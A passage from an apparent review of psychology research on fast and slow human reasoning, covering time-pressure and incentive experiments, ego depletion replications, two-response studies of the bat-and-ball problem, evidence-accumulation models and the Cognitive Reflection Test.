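Lawson and colleagues included a control group, so they could separate the harm of hurrying from the benefit of slowing down. Asking people to reflect raised accuracy by only 2.7 points. The gain was statistically significant in just one of their five main analyses, and it disappeared once they accounted for the reflection group happening to know slightly more about probability. Many earlier experiments compared fast and slow thinking without a control group, so their results could have come entirely from the harm of rushing people.

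People may fail to benefit from extra thought because they don't know the rule a problem requires. To test this, Lawson and colleagues had given everyone some easier questions at least a day earlier. One asked whether a car owned by a woman named Sally is more likely to be green, to have Bluetooth speakers, or to have both features. The same rule applies as in the Linda problem, but no stereotype makes the combination tempting.

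In the control group, people who had answered both easy questions about a rule correctly solved 68.5 percent of the harder problems that depended on it, compared with 26.5 percent for people who had missed both. Some of this difference may reflect general ability. But knowing the relevant rule predicted success better than knowing one of the other rules did, so specific knowledge also seems to matter.

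Lawson and colleagues found no sign, however, that the request to reflect helped people who knew the rule more than others, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. Perhaps people who know a rule and have enough time already do most of the useful thinking unprompted. There was weak evidence that hurrying hurt them more, which would fit this explanation, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

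Instructions have worked better with logic problems. Lawson and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who were told to think logically did better than a control group. Thompson (2018) notes that such instructions improve accuracy only among people with high cognitive capacity. Beucler and De Neys report a similar pattern from a large meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies), in which the people who made the most biased errors were the least likely to correct them by thinking for longer.

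Slower answers are sometimes worse. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, asked students to predict six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, imagining that they would win a dollar for each correct prediction. Many people predict red four times and green twice, to match the proportions. On average this wins

4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = $3.33

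whereas predicting red every time wins 6 × 2/3 = $4. Students who took longer were less likely to choose the better strategy. They also did worse on questions about sample size, such as whether a better squash player is more likely to win a longer game. But they did better on the two trays of marbles, and on base-rate problems their speed made no difference.

Corser and colleagues did not control how long people took, so their results don't show that extra time caused the errors. People may take longer because they find a problem confusing. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports that people were less accurate when they had a shorter deadline, but that under any given deadline their slowest answers were the least accurate. Someone who looked only at response times would wrongly conclude that hurrying improved accuracy.

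### Paying for correct answers

If people make reasoning errors because they don't try hard enough, large enough payments for correct answers should eliminate those errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some students could earn no bonus for correct answers, some could earn an ordinary laboratory bonus, and some could earn a bonus 100 times as large, which was more than a month's income.

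With the largest payments, students took 40 percent longer to answer, so they do seem to have tried harder. The results differed by task:

- On the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, accuracy rose from about 35 percent to 48 percent.
- In problems that test for base-rate neglect, performance changed little.
- Anchoring also persisted.
- Large payments did little for contingent thinking, which means working out what would follow in each possible case, as people need to do in Wason's four-card task.

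Lawson and colleagues suggest that effort helped on the Cognitive Reflection Test because most people know enough arithmetic to solve at least one of its problems. A student who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a description can't learn it by trying harder for a minute. This explanation fits the results, although Enke and colleagues did not test it directly. Beucler and De Neys add that large payments can even worsen performance on some kinds of problem.

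The 13-point improvement is good evidence that some people get problems like the bat-and-ball problem wrong because they don't try hard enough. But even with more than a month's income at stake, students got about half of the answers wrong, so the idea that people are "cognitive misers" is at best a partial explanation of their errors. Smaller rewards had less effect. Students working for ordinary laboratory payments took no longer than unpaid students, and Lawson and colleagues' 50-cent bonus raised accuracy by less than two points.

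### Cooperation under time pressure

Researchers have also used these methods to study questions with no agreed correct answer, such as moral dilemmas and judgments about risk. Studies of cooperation are a useful test of the methods because many laboratories have repeated the same experiment.

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people were more generous when they decided quickly. In anonymous groups of four, each player received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player who put in $1 got back only 50 cents, but the group gained a dollar. Rand and colleagues told some people to decide within 10 seconds and made others wait at least 10 seconds. The hurried players contributed more, which suggested that people are intuitively cooperative and become selfish when they deliberate.

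Other researchers had argued the opposite, that people need self-control to overcome selfish impulses. De Neys points out that both views depend on exclusivity, because each assumes that intuition favors one choice and that the other requires deliberation.

In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. They analyzed the results once with everyone assigned to a condition and once, as Rand and colleagues had done, with only the people who obeyed the time limits. The table shows how much more the hurried players contributed, in percentage points of the money they had.

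| Experiment | Everyone | Only people who obeyed the time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rand, Greene and Nowak | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| 21-laboratory replication | −0.4 | 10.4 |

The effect in the replication appeared only in analyses that excluded participants who broke the timing rules. About 66 percent of the hurried group missed the 10-second limit, while only 7.5 percent of the other group answered too early. These analyses therefore compared the fastest third of the hurried group with nearly all of the other group.

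Excluding players who miss the deadline can make time pressure appear to raise contributions when it has no effect. Suppose that half of all players decide quickly and give 80 percent of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 40 percent, and that time pressure changes nobody's contribution. The hurried and unhurried groups then both give 60 percent on average. But if the slow players in the hurried group miss the deadline and the researchers exclude them, that group's average rises to 80 percent, 20 points above the unhurried group's.

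Including everyone avoids this problem, but if most people ignore the deadline, a real effect of time pressure will look smaller than it is. The 21 laboratories therefore can't rule out a small effect. But they found no sign of one in the predicted direction, and their results fit the explanation that excluding slow players produced the difference.

The same problem can affect reasoning experiments. Excluding people who miss a deadline will overstate the hurried group's accuracy if slow reasoners are more likely to be wrong, as in the causal reasoning experiments, and understate it if slow reasoners are more careful. Experimenters can avoid this by setting a deadline that nearly everyone can meet, but a longer deadline also gives people more time to deliberate.

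Later meta-analyses of cooperation found small effects at most. In 2019, Rand combined studies that had limited deliberation or encouraged intuition, and found that these methods raised cooperation by 3.1 percentage points on average. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analyzed 82 experiments and also found a small positive effect overall, but they found no detectable effect when they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion rather than reason.

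People who read an instruction to follow their emotions may guess what the experimenter expects, or may think of generosity as the emotional choice. These six experiments are therefore weaker evidence about intuition than experiments that use a deadline or a memory task. Even if the 3.1-point effect is real, most people would make the same choice with or without the instruction.

### Ego depletion

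According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control runs down with use, so people who have just resisted one temptation are worse at resisting the next. If correcting an intuition takes self-control, people should also be more prone to bias after a tiring task. Kahneman used the idea prominently in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to explain why System 2 sometimes fails to intervene.

In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students in front of radishes, chocolates and freshly baked cookies. Some could eat the sweets and others only the radishes. All of them then worked on a puzzle without knowing that it had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the others after about 19. Many more experiments seemed to support the theory. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of it and estimated an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. The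 standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.

In 2016, Hagger and colleagues published a test with 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Participants watched words on a screen. One group had to press a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". The other had to hold back if the "e" was next to another vowel or one letter away from one, which took more self-control. Both groups then did a second task that required them to ignore distracting information. The estimated depletion effect, meaning how much worse the group with the harder first task did on the second, was 0.04 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, 51.6 percent of the group with the easier first task would do better than the average person in the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

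Supporters of the theory objected that the letter task might not have tired anyone's self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had long worked on ego depletion, then led another test with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each using one of two other procedures. The effect, published in 2021, was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. When Vohs and colleagues included people whom their plan had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and significant, and it was larger among people who said they felt tired. Vohs and colleagues had not planned these analyses, so the findings are better treated as ideas for future experiments than as confirmation.

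Both tests make it unlikely that brief acts of self-control use up a supply that System 2 needs. They don't show that exhausted people reason as well as rested ones, since a few minutes of a laboratory task is very different from a night without sleep. De Neys's experiment with the dots doesn't depend on any such supply. His students had to remember the pattern while they reasoned, and the theory that deliberation uses working memory predicts interference only while they held the pattern in mind.

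## Experiments that collect a fast answer and then a slow one

When someone with unlimited time solves a conflict problem, we can't tell from the answer alone whether they thought of the tempting answer and corrected it, as the default-interventionist account holds, or had the right answer from the start. In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues had people answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after as much thought as they wanted. People spent little time on the second answer and hardly ever changed the first, so those who ended up with the right answer had often started with it. But Thompson and colleagues had only asked people to be quick, and some might have deliberated before giving their first answer.

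### How a trial works

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tried to prevent this in a series of experiments with base-rate problems and syllogisms. With a deadline, a base-rate trial went like this:

1. A sentence names two groups, such as clowns and accountants.
2. Two seconds later, a second sentence describes "Person L" in one word, such as "funny".
3. After another two seconds, the numbers appear (for example, 5 clowns and 995 accountants), and the person has to choose the group that Person L more likely belongs to.
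4. The person has three seconds to click on an answer, then rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
5. The same problem comes back with no time limit. The person answers again and gives a second confidence rating.

To choose the deadline, Bago and De Neys had 52 other people read the problems and click a random answer. This took 2.9 seconds on average for base-rate problems and 2.6 for syllogisms, so a three-second limit left little time for anything beyond reading. One experiment used only an instruction to be quick, a second used the deadline, a third gave people four dots to remember during the first answer, and a fourth combined the deadline and the dots. In all, 419 people took part.

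Each trial produces one of four patterns. The table shows how common they were on conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People's first answer was already right for 74.8 percent of the base-rate problems they eventually got right (30.0 out of 40.1), and for 87.6 percent of the syllogisms. If correct answers required deliberation, nearly all of them should be in the third row instead.

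The same table shows that people gained little from thinking again. They corrected about 15 percent of their wrong first answers on base-rate problems and 11 percent on syllogisms, but they also abandoned some right answers. The net gain from unlimited time was 7 percentage points on base-rate problems and just over 2 on syllogisms.

Making deliberation harder didn't reduce the share of trials in which people were right both times. On syllogisms, that share was 35 percent when people were only told to give their first answer quickly, and 50 percent when they also had a deadline and a pattern of dots to remember. This is hard to explain if the first answers were right because people had deliberated a little before giving them.

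Guessing is a more serious worry, because each problem had only two possible answers. On no-conflict syllogisms, where belief and logic agree, 23 percent of first answers were wrong. If all of those were unlucky guesses, there should have been about as many lucky ones. People who guessed equally often on conflict syllogisms would then get about 23 percent right by luck, which is half of the 46 percent they got right at first. By the same calculation, luck would account for only 8 of the 33 percent they got right at first on conflict base-rate problems. Both estimates of luck are probably too high, because lucky guessers would often have switched to the tempting answer once they had time to think, and few people went from right to wrong. People were also fairly consistent. On base-rate problems, 60 percent showed the same pattern on every conflict problem, although only 35 percent did on syllogisms.

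Two years later, in *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used the method in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. This was a harder test of their view because the problem was the standard example of one that people solve only by correcting their first answer. Many of those who solved it after deliberating had already solved it under time pressure and mental load. Bago and De Neys suggest that these people use the extra time to check a correct intuition. Only a minority solved the problem at all, though, so this describes only how a few people succeed. Researchers have since used the same design to study moral choices.

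### Doubts about a wrong answer

The confidence ratings provide a second kind of evidence. If people who answer 10 cents don't notice anything wrong, they should be as confident as they are on a no-conflict problem. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) compared the bat-and-ball problem with a version that has no tempting wrong answer. People who got the original wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the other version. Psychologists call signs like this conflict detection. Other experimenters have found that people who give the biased answer take longer on conflict problems, and some have looked for signs of conflict in the brain.

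If doubt appears before people can deliberate, it could help explain what makes them stop and think, which is the problem De Neys raised for older dual-process theories. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, looked for this early doubt with trivia questions. Most people who read "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They miss the wrong name because Moses and Noah have so much in common. When the question mentions Nixon instead, people are much more likely to notice.

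In the first experiment, 100 people answered 20 questions, half of which contained a wrong word. The options included "This question can't be answered in this form", which was the correct choice for the distorted questions. People had five seconds to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of four crosses. Another group, with no time limit, had taken 7.2 seconds on average to answer distorted questions correctly. The second experiment cut the limit to four seconds and had people remember a pattern of five dots in a larger grid.

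| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted questions right at first | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Distorted questions right in the end | 35.9% | 34.4% |
| Share of final correct answers already right at first | 46.1% | 28.1% |
| Confidence in wrong first answers to distorted questions | 72.1% | 70.7% |
| Confidence in right first answers to normal questions | 90.3% | 87.0% |

Deliberation contributed more to correct answers here than in the base-rate and syllogism experiments. Under the stricter conditions, most people who ended up with the right answer had begun with the wrong one. The fall from 46 to 28 percent also suggests that some of the fast correct answers in the first experiment depended on a little deliberation. The tighter limits led Beucler and colleagues to discard almost a third of the trials in the second experiment, which could have biased the result in the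 same way as in the cooperation experiments. But their findings barely changed when they put the discarded trials back and counted missed deadlines as errors.

Confidence in wrong answers, by contrast, was about the same in both experiments, so the doubt seems to arise quickly. Much of that doubt came from people who went on to correct themselves. Among people who were wrong both times, the drop in confidence was small, and in the first experiment it narrowly missed statistical significance once Beucler and colleagues left out "Don't know" answers. The researchers had also warned participants that some questions were impossible to answer, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversation.

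Some researchers have looked for conflict detection and not found it. In 2016, Eoin Travers and colleagues tracked people's mouse movements as they chose among possible answers to Cognitive Reflection Test problems. People who chose the right answer first moved toward the tempting wrong one, but those who chose the tempting answer showed no pull toward the right one. Mouse tracking may be too crude to detect slight doubt, but this is what one would expect if the right answer had never occurred to the people who got the problem wrong.

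### Is fast logic really logic?

Conflict detection also appears in a task that doesn't call for logic. In 2011, Simon Handley and colleagues asked people to judge whether a conclusion was believable, ignoring the argument for it. For example, the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; roses are flowers" is invalid but has a believable conclusion. People were slower and made more mistakes when believability and validity disagreed, so they seemed to be processing the logic without meaning to.

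Handley later helped to cast doubt on this interpretation. Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, compared real logical arguments with arguments whose premises leave the conclusion open. Consider these two:

- If an animal is a dog, it barks. This animal barks. So it is a dog.
- If an animal is a dog, it barks. This animal barks. So it is not a dog.

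Neither conclusion follows, since seals bark too, but the first argument looks stronger than the second. Someone with a fast sense of logic should treat the two alike. In three experiments with 504 people in total, this misleading appearance of validity interfered with judgments of believability as much as real validity did. Ghasemi and colleagues concluded that people draw quick inferences from superficial features of an argument that usually accompany validity. A follow-up paper, *Illusory intuitive inferences* (Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth, 2023), traced these apparent logical intuitions to matching, the same kind of shortcut that Evans found in Wason's card task.

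A similar shortcut would work on Bago and De Neys's base-rate problems. With 995 accountants and 5 clowns, anyone who picks the larger group gets the right answer. A fast correct answer reached this way still counts against the view that only deliberation can produce one. But the same shortcut would give the wrong answer when a strong description outweighs a modest difference in group size. A shortcut like this is harder to find for the bat-and-ball problem, because nothing in its wording matches 5 cents.

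### How long the wrong intuition survives

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem in 2023, with 72,310 participants. They wanted to know what it takes to get people to abandon the wrong answer of 10 cents. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quotes many of the results.

| What people were asked or told | Effect |
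|---|---|
| "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | 23% solved it, compared with 13% without the warning |
| "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer" | 16 to 23 points more solved it |
| Consider whether the answer could be 5 cents | 31% solved it |
| Enter 5 cents as the answer | 77% did so |

Other warnings did no better overall. Their effects ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 17. The hint helped more, but in eight experiments with 7,766 people, many participants still failed, and in some experiments most did. Meyer and Frederick therefore divide people who answer 10 cents into the "careless", who find the right answer once they learn that theirs is wrong, and the "hopeless", who don't. Some of the 23 percent who failed to enter 5 cents probably never read the instruction, so inattention may account for some of the other failures too.

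CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from Meyer's own university, describes an experiment on how people check answers. When Meyer and Frederick simply gave people the prices $100 and $10, hardly anyone mistakenly thought that they differed by $100. But among people who had come up with the same prices themselves as a solution to the problem, three-quarters tried to justify the claim that the prices differed by that much. These people could surely subtract 10 from 100, so having an answer of their own seems to have changed how they checked it.

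Meyer and Frederick propose that people do check their answers, but only roughly. An answer of 10 cents implies a difference of 90 cents, which is close enough to a dollar for people to accept. Suppose instead that the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs only 30 cents more than the ball. Subtracting gives 80 cents for the ball and leaves 30 cents for the bat, a mistake that is hard to miss because the bat should cost more. As Meyer and Frederick reduced the difference between the prices, people slowed down and the share who solved the problem rose from 14 to 57 percent.

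These findings conflict with the two-response experiments less than they seem to, because Bago and De Neys also found that people seldom correct a wrong first answer. The dispute is about the people who get the problem right. Meyer points out that they take much longer than others and that fewer people succeed under a time limit or mental load, as one would expect if the solution took deliberation. He also notes that participants in the two-response studies were given several versions of the problem, and many of the fast correct answers came on later ones. By then, some people may have worked out the method and quickly reapplied it. Meyer and Frederick think it is important to distinguish this from intuiting the answer.

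In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people the problem repeatedly. Most stayed biased throughout, in both their first and final answers. The rare people who learned to correct themselves gave correct first answers on later problems. Such learning is too uncommon to change the overall results much, but since few people solve the problem at all, a handful of learners could still give a large share of the fast correct answers. First answers to the first problem would be better evidence, because no one has had a chance to learn.

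Researchers can also study the question by having people think aloud. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports that in his own research the rate of correct answers without reflection ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates coming from the bat-and-ball problem. This evidence suggests that Meyer and Frederick may be too skeptical, though people may not voice every step of their thinking. Byrd notes that both sides accept that some correct answers come without reflection, but disagree about how many do and how people reach them. He also points out that the answer "10 cents" is not a perfect example of System 1 at work, because people often know they got it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10.

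### Why thinking longer may not help

People may keep a wrong answer because they don't stop to think, or because thinking doesn't give them a reason to change it. In *Thinking in Vain*, Beucler and colleagues (2026) modeled the second possibility. Their model is based on the experiment in which 151 people judged many combinations of base rates and stereotypes, and most relied mainly on the stereotype.

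The model is an evidence-accumulation model, a type psychologists have long used for simple decisions such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. In these models, a person collects small, noisy pieces of evidence, some for one answer and some for the other, and gives an answer when the running total reaches the boundary on that answer's side. The drift is the average direction and speed of the total. The distance to the boundary represents caution, so a more careful person collects more evidence before deciding. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) had already applied such a model to syllogisms in *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*.

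In the base-rate model, drift is a weighted sum of the base rate and the stereotype. In the problem with 900 artists and 100 lawyers, the base rate favors an artist by 9 to 1. Suppose that the description is 2.6 times as likely to fit a lawyer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the evidence for an artist is

ln 9 − ln 2.6 = 2.20 − 0.96 = 1.24

This is positive, so the total tends to move toward "artist". Now suppose that someone gives the stereotype three times its proper weight:

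2.20 − 3 × 0.96 = −0.68

The total now tends to move toward "lawyer", so the longer this person accumulates evidence, the more likely they are to reach the wrong boundary.

A simplified textbook version of the model shows how much extra caution helps. It is not the model that Beucler and colleagues fitted to their data. Let v be the drift, with positive values pointing toward the correct answer, and let a be the distance from the starting point to either boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, then

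accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

| Drift v | Accuracy when a = 1 | Accuracy when a = 2 | Average time when a = 1 | Average time when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 55% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| −0.5 | 27% | 12% | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Doubling caution raises accuracy by 15 points for someone with good evidence and by about 2 points for someone with almost no useful evidence, who also takes the longest to answer. It lowers accuracy for someone whose evidence points the wrong way. Beucler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own model, in which people deliberate too little when it would help and too much otherwise.

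Confidence fits the same pattern. In an earlier paper on the experiment, Beucler and colleagues assume that people keep collecting evidence for a moment after they choose, and that this later evidence determines how sure they feel. Someone who gives the base rate almost no weight therefore has little reason to doubt a wrong answer. For most participants, a single evidence signal accounted for their choices, confidence and response times. The model doesn't need two separate kinds of thinking to do this, although its success in one task doesn't show that people never use two.

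To test the prediction about longer thought, Beucler and colleagues reanalyzed earlier reasoning experiments with 2,428 participants. Among the most biased people, thinking longer did not lead to substantially more corrected errors. This supports the main idea, but finding no improvement is weaker evidence than finding the fall in accuracy shown in the last row of the table. The textbook version of the model also assumes that drift stays the same however long a person thinks, so it describes people who think for longer in the same way. More time could help a great deal if someone suddenly notices the base rate, or realizes that "more than" doesn't mean "costs", because that changes the evidence.

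### Training the first answer

If the trouble lies in the evidence, explaining a problem should help more than telling people to be careful. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tested a very short explanation that gave the correct answer and showed why 10 cents is wrong. The explanation contained no algebra, to avoid making anyone anxious about mathematics, and didn't mention the shortcut of halving the tempting answer.

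In a preliminary study, 104 people who didn't already know the answer tried the original problem, and 21 percent solved it. After the explanation, 68 percent solved a version about a banana and an apple. They then read a second explanation and had 6.5 seconds to read and answer a problem about pens and pencils. Of the 89 people who answered in time, 54 percent were right, compared with 25 percent of the same people on the original problem. If the 15 who missed the deadline count as wrong, the figure is 46 percent. The last problem offered four options, so some people may have guessed correctly.

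The 47-point gain on the second problem is about twice what Meyer and Frederick got by telling people that 10 cents was wrong. The participants and methods were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it makes sense that people benefit more from learning why an answer is wrong. Almost a third still got the second problem wrong.

Boissin and colleagues then ran two proper two-response studies, each with 99 people. About half received the training, and the rest solved problems without any explanation. After training, most people gave the right answer the first time, under time pressure and mental load, and no longer had to correct themselves. Boissin and colleagues retested the second study's participants two months later, and the improvement in their first answers had lasted.

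A few minutes of instruction can therefore teach people to quickly solve a problem that most otherwise never solve, even with unlimited time. This supports De Neys's idea that correct intuitions can come from practice. It also fits Meyer and Frederick's suspicion that some apparent intuitions are really methods people have learned to apply quickly. A method fast enough to work under load may be hard to distinguish from an intuition.

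It is less clear how far the benefits extend to other kinds of problem. The problems about the banana, the apple, the pens and the pencils all have the same structure as the bat and ball. Learning to solve them doesn't teach someone how to combine a stereotype with a base rate, or how to decide whether whales can walk given that all mammals can. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues tried a broader course, training 147 French speakers on base-rate problems and problems like Linda's as well as on the bat and ball.

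## Individual differences and brain measurements

Even without training, some people solve many more conflict problems than others. Psychologists have investigated why with ability tests and recordings of brain activity. Most of this evidence is correlational because researchers can't assign people to be clever or reflective, as they can assign them a deadline. A good education could also raise several test scores at once.

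### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test consists of the bat-and-ball problem and two others:

- If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets?
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake?

The correct answers are 5 minutes and 47 days, though 100 minutes and 24 days are tempting. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in the same time. The patch doubles every day, so it covers half the lake one day before it covers all of it.

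The score is the number of correct answers. It averaged 1.24 among Frederick's participants, and university averages ranged from 0.57 at Toledo to 2.18 at MIT. Many participants also made hypothetical choices about money. The table compares people who got every question wrong with people who got every question right.

| Choice | Scored 0 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,800 next month over $3,400 this month | 35% | 60% |
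| A 90% chance of $5,000 over $1,000 for sure | 52% | 74% |
| A 75% chance of winning $200 over winning $100 for sure | 19% | 38% |
| A 75% chance of losing $200 over losing $100 for sure | 54% | 31% |

Waiting a month for the extra $400 is like earning 280 percent interest a year. A 75 percent chance of winning $200 is worth $150 on average, but most low scorers chose a certain $100 instead. More than half of them accepted a 75 percent chance of losing $200, an average loss of $150, to avoid a certain loss of $100. High scorers didn't switch in this way.

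The two groups differed less when the case for waiting was weaker. Given a choice between $100 now and $1,100 in ten years, 47 percent of low scorers and 57 percent of high scorers chose to wait. Frederick notes that a thoughtful person could have good reasons to take the money now, such as inflation or the risk that the promised payment never comes.

Comparing only the top and bottom scorers makes the test look more powerful than it is. Across all scores, the correlation was 0.22 with accepting favorable gambles and 0.12 with patience. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the test has in common with each measure, about 5 percent for accepting gambles and 1 percent for patience.

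The link with risk may also be partly an illusion. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, argues that researchers have mistaken careless choices for caution. Suppose someone prefers the gamble in 8 out of 10 choices but answers 4 of the 10 at random. On average, this person will take the gamble about 7 times and look more cautious than they are. Random answers can't explain everything in the table, though. They would push the share of low scorers who gamble toward 50 percent, but only 19 percent accepted the 75 percent chance of winning $200.

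### Reflection, arithmetic or intelligence?

Frederick designed the test to measure whether people resist giving the first answer that comes to mind. But someone who resists saying "10 cents" still has to calculate the right price. As Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, it is therefore unclear how much a good score depends on reflection and how much on skill with numbers.

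Frederick's correlations suggest that ability matters a great deal. Scores on the test correlated 0.46 with scores on the math section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, and 0.43 with a 50-question intelligence test that employers use. The correlation with a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking was only 0.22, but such questionnaires may be poor measures of what people do. Women in Frederick's sample said they deliberated longer than men did, but they scored lower on the test (1.03 against 1.47), and more of their mistakes were the tempting answers. A later meta-analysis, *Sex Differences in Cognitive Reflection* (2024), found that men's advantage was small and varied with the type of test, especially among numerical tests.

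Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, combined earlier studies, with up to 20,307 people in a single analysis. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 percent of the variation in reflection scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.83. Otero and colleagues found no evidence of a separate reflection factor.

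Meyer, Attali and colleagues, including Frederick and Kahneman, reached the opposite conclusion in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024). They report that the test predicts many beliefs, preferences and judgments better than ordinary math tests do, and that reflection explains all of this advantage. They also show how to measure reflection without math.

In *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) had already developed questions that depend less on skill with numbers. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people answer first, but the runner is now second. Questions without arithmetic still require intelligence, though, and Otero and colleagues got similar results for verbal and numerical versions of the test.

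The two findings may be compatible, even if the conclusions drawn from them are harder to reconcile. If intelligence and numerical ability explain 69 percent of the variation in scores, 31 percent remains unexplained. Some of that is probably noise, but the rest could be enough to make the test a better predictor than a math exam. Willingness to check an answer could also raise scores on intelligence tests, in which case a statistical analysis would count some reflection as intelligence.

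If high scorers do well because they stop and think, they should take longer to answer. Earlier studies found a link between scores and response times, but *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* did not. It also found no correlation between reflection and diligence, prudence or perfectionism, traits one would expect in people who habitually check their work. A low score on the Cognitive Reflection Test is therefore weak evidence that someone didn't try.

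### Which biases ability predicts

If intelligent people are better at correcting their intuitions, they should be less prone to bias in general. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that this was true of only some biases. In seven studies, cognitive ability was uncorrelated with anchoring, framing effects, base-rate neglect and the error in the Linda problem, among others. In a further experiment, people with higher ability were less prone to belief bias and to matching bias in Wason's card task. They were also less likely to choose the large tray of marbles, or to predict a mixture of colors when always predicting the more common color would win more often.

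Stanovich and West attribute the difference to where a person's reasoning goes wrong. The person may not know the rule the problem requires, may know it but not notice that it applies, or may notice but be unable to set aside the tempting answer long enough to work out the right one. Ability should help most in the last case, because holding back one answer while calculating another uses working memory.

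An experiment's design affects whether people notice a problem. In many framing experiments, each person reads only one version of the question, so even a very intelligent person has nothing to compare it with. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the British Psychological Society, describes framing, anchoring and base-rate neglect as quite independent of intelligence in experiments of this kind. When the same person answers many questions with different numbers, the numbers are harder to overlook, and ability may matter more.

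Missing knowledge can also hide the effect of ability. If nobody in a group knows how to combine a base rate with a description, the cleverest members will do no better than the rest. But some knowledge of probability is associated with ability. People judging from a description whether a man is a lawyer or an artist often forget to ask how well it fits artists. In *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, Stanovich and West (1998) tested more than 900 people and found that those who saw that such a question was relevant and used the answer properly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability.

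Most of the evidence that ability doesn't matter comes from university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. This narrower range makes any correlation with ability look smaller. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and a combined measure of rationality in a sample of 331 people. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves about 70 percent of the variation in rationality unexplained.

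More working memory might make some biases worse. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, gave 86 people a framing problem and found a pronounced effect only in those with high working memory capacity. They suggest that these people thought more about the details of the wording. The study was small and conflicts with Stanovich and West's finding of no relationship. It is safer to conclude only that a good working memory gives little protection against framing.

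### Ability and first answers

When ability does predict correct answers, dual-process theorists have usually assumed that it helps people correct a wrong intuition. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) tested this with two-response experiments. Ability correlated 0.44 with getting the first answer right and only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. More able people were better at both, but their advantage was mainly in their first answers, before they had time to deliberate.

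The gap between the correlations of 0.44 and 0.22 may exaggerate the difference, because few people correct a wrong answer in these experiments, and a rare outcome leaves less variation for ability to predict. But even if the two correlations were equal, the first would be hard to explain if ability helped only through deliberation.

Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, found similar evidence with a different method. They based it on the Stroop task, in which people name the color of the ink in which a word is printed. If the word "red" is in blue ink, people are slow to say "blue", because they read the word without meaning to. In the reasoning version, 112 students judged conclusions by logic on some trials and by belief on others. For example:

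All cars are blurbs. All blurbs are cheap. So all cars are cheap.

The conclusion follows from the premises but is false in the real world, so the right answer is "valid" when the screen shows LOGIC and "unbelievable" when it shows BELIEF.

On conflict problems, students with less cognitive ability did better when they judged by belief, while students with more ability did better when they judged by logic. This suggests that logic interfered when the higher-ability students were supposed to ignore it. If belief always came first and logic took effort, everyone should have found it easy to ignore the logic. In a second experiment, Thompson and colleagues gave 224 people base-rate problems and found the same reversal between ability groups, with or without a strict deadline.

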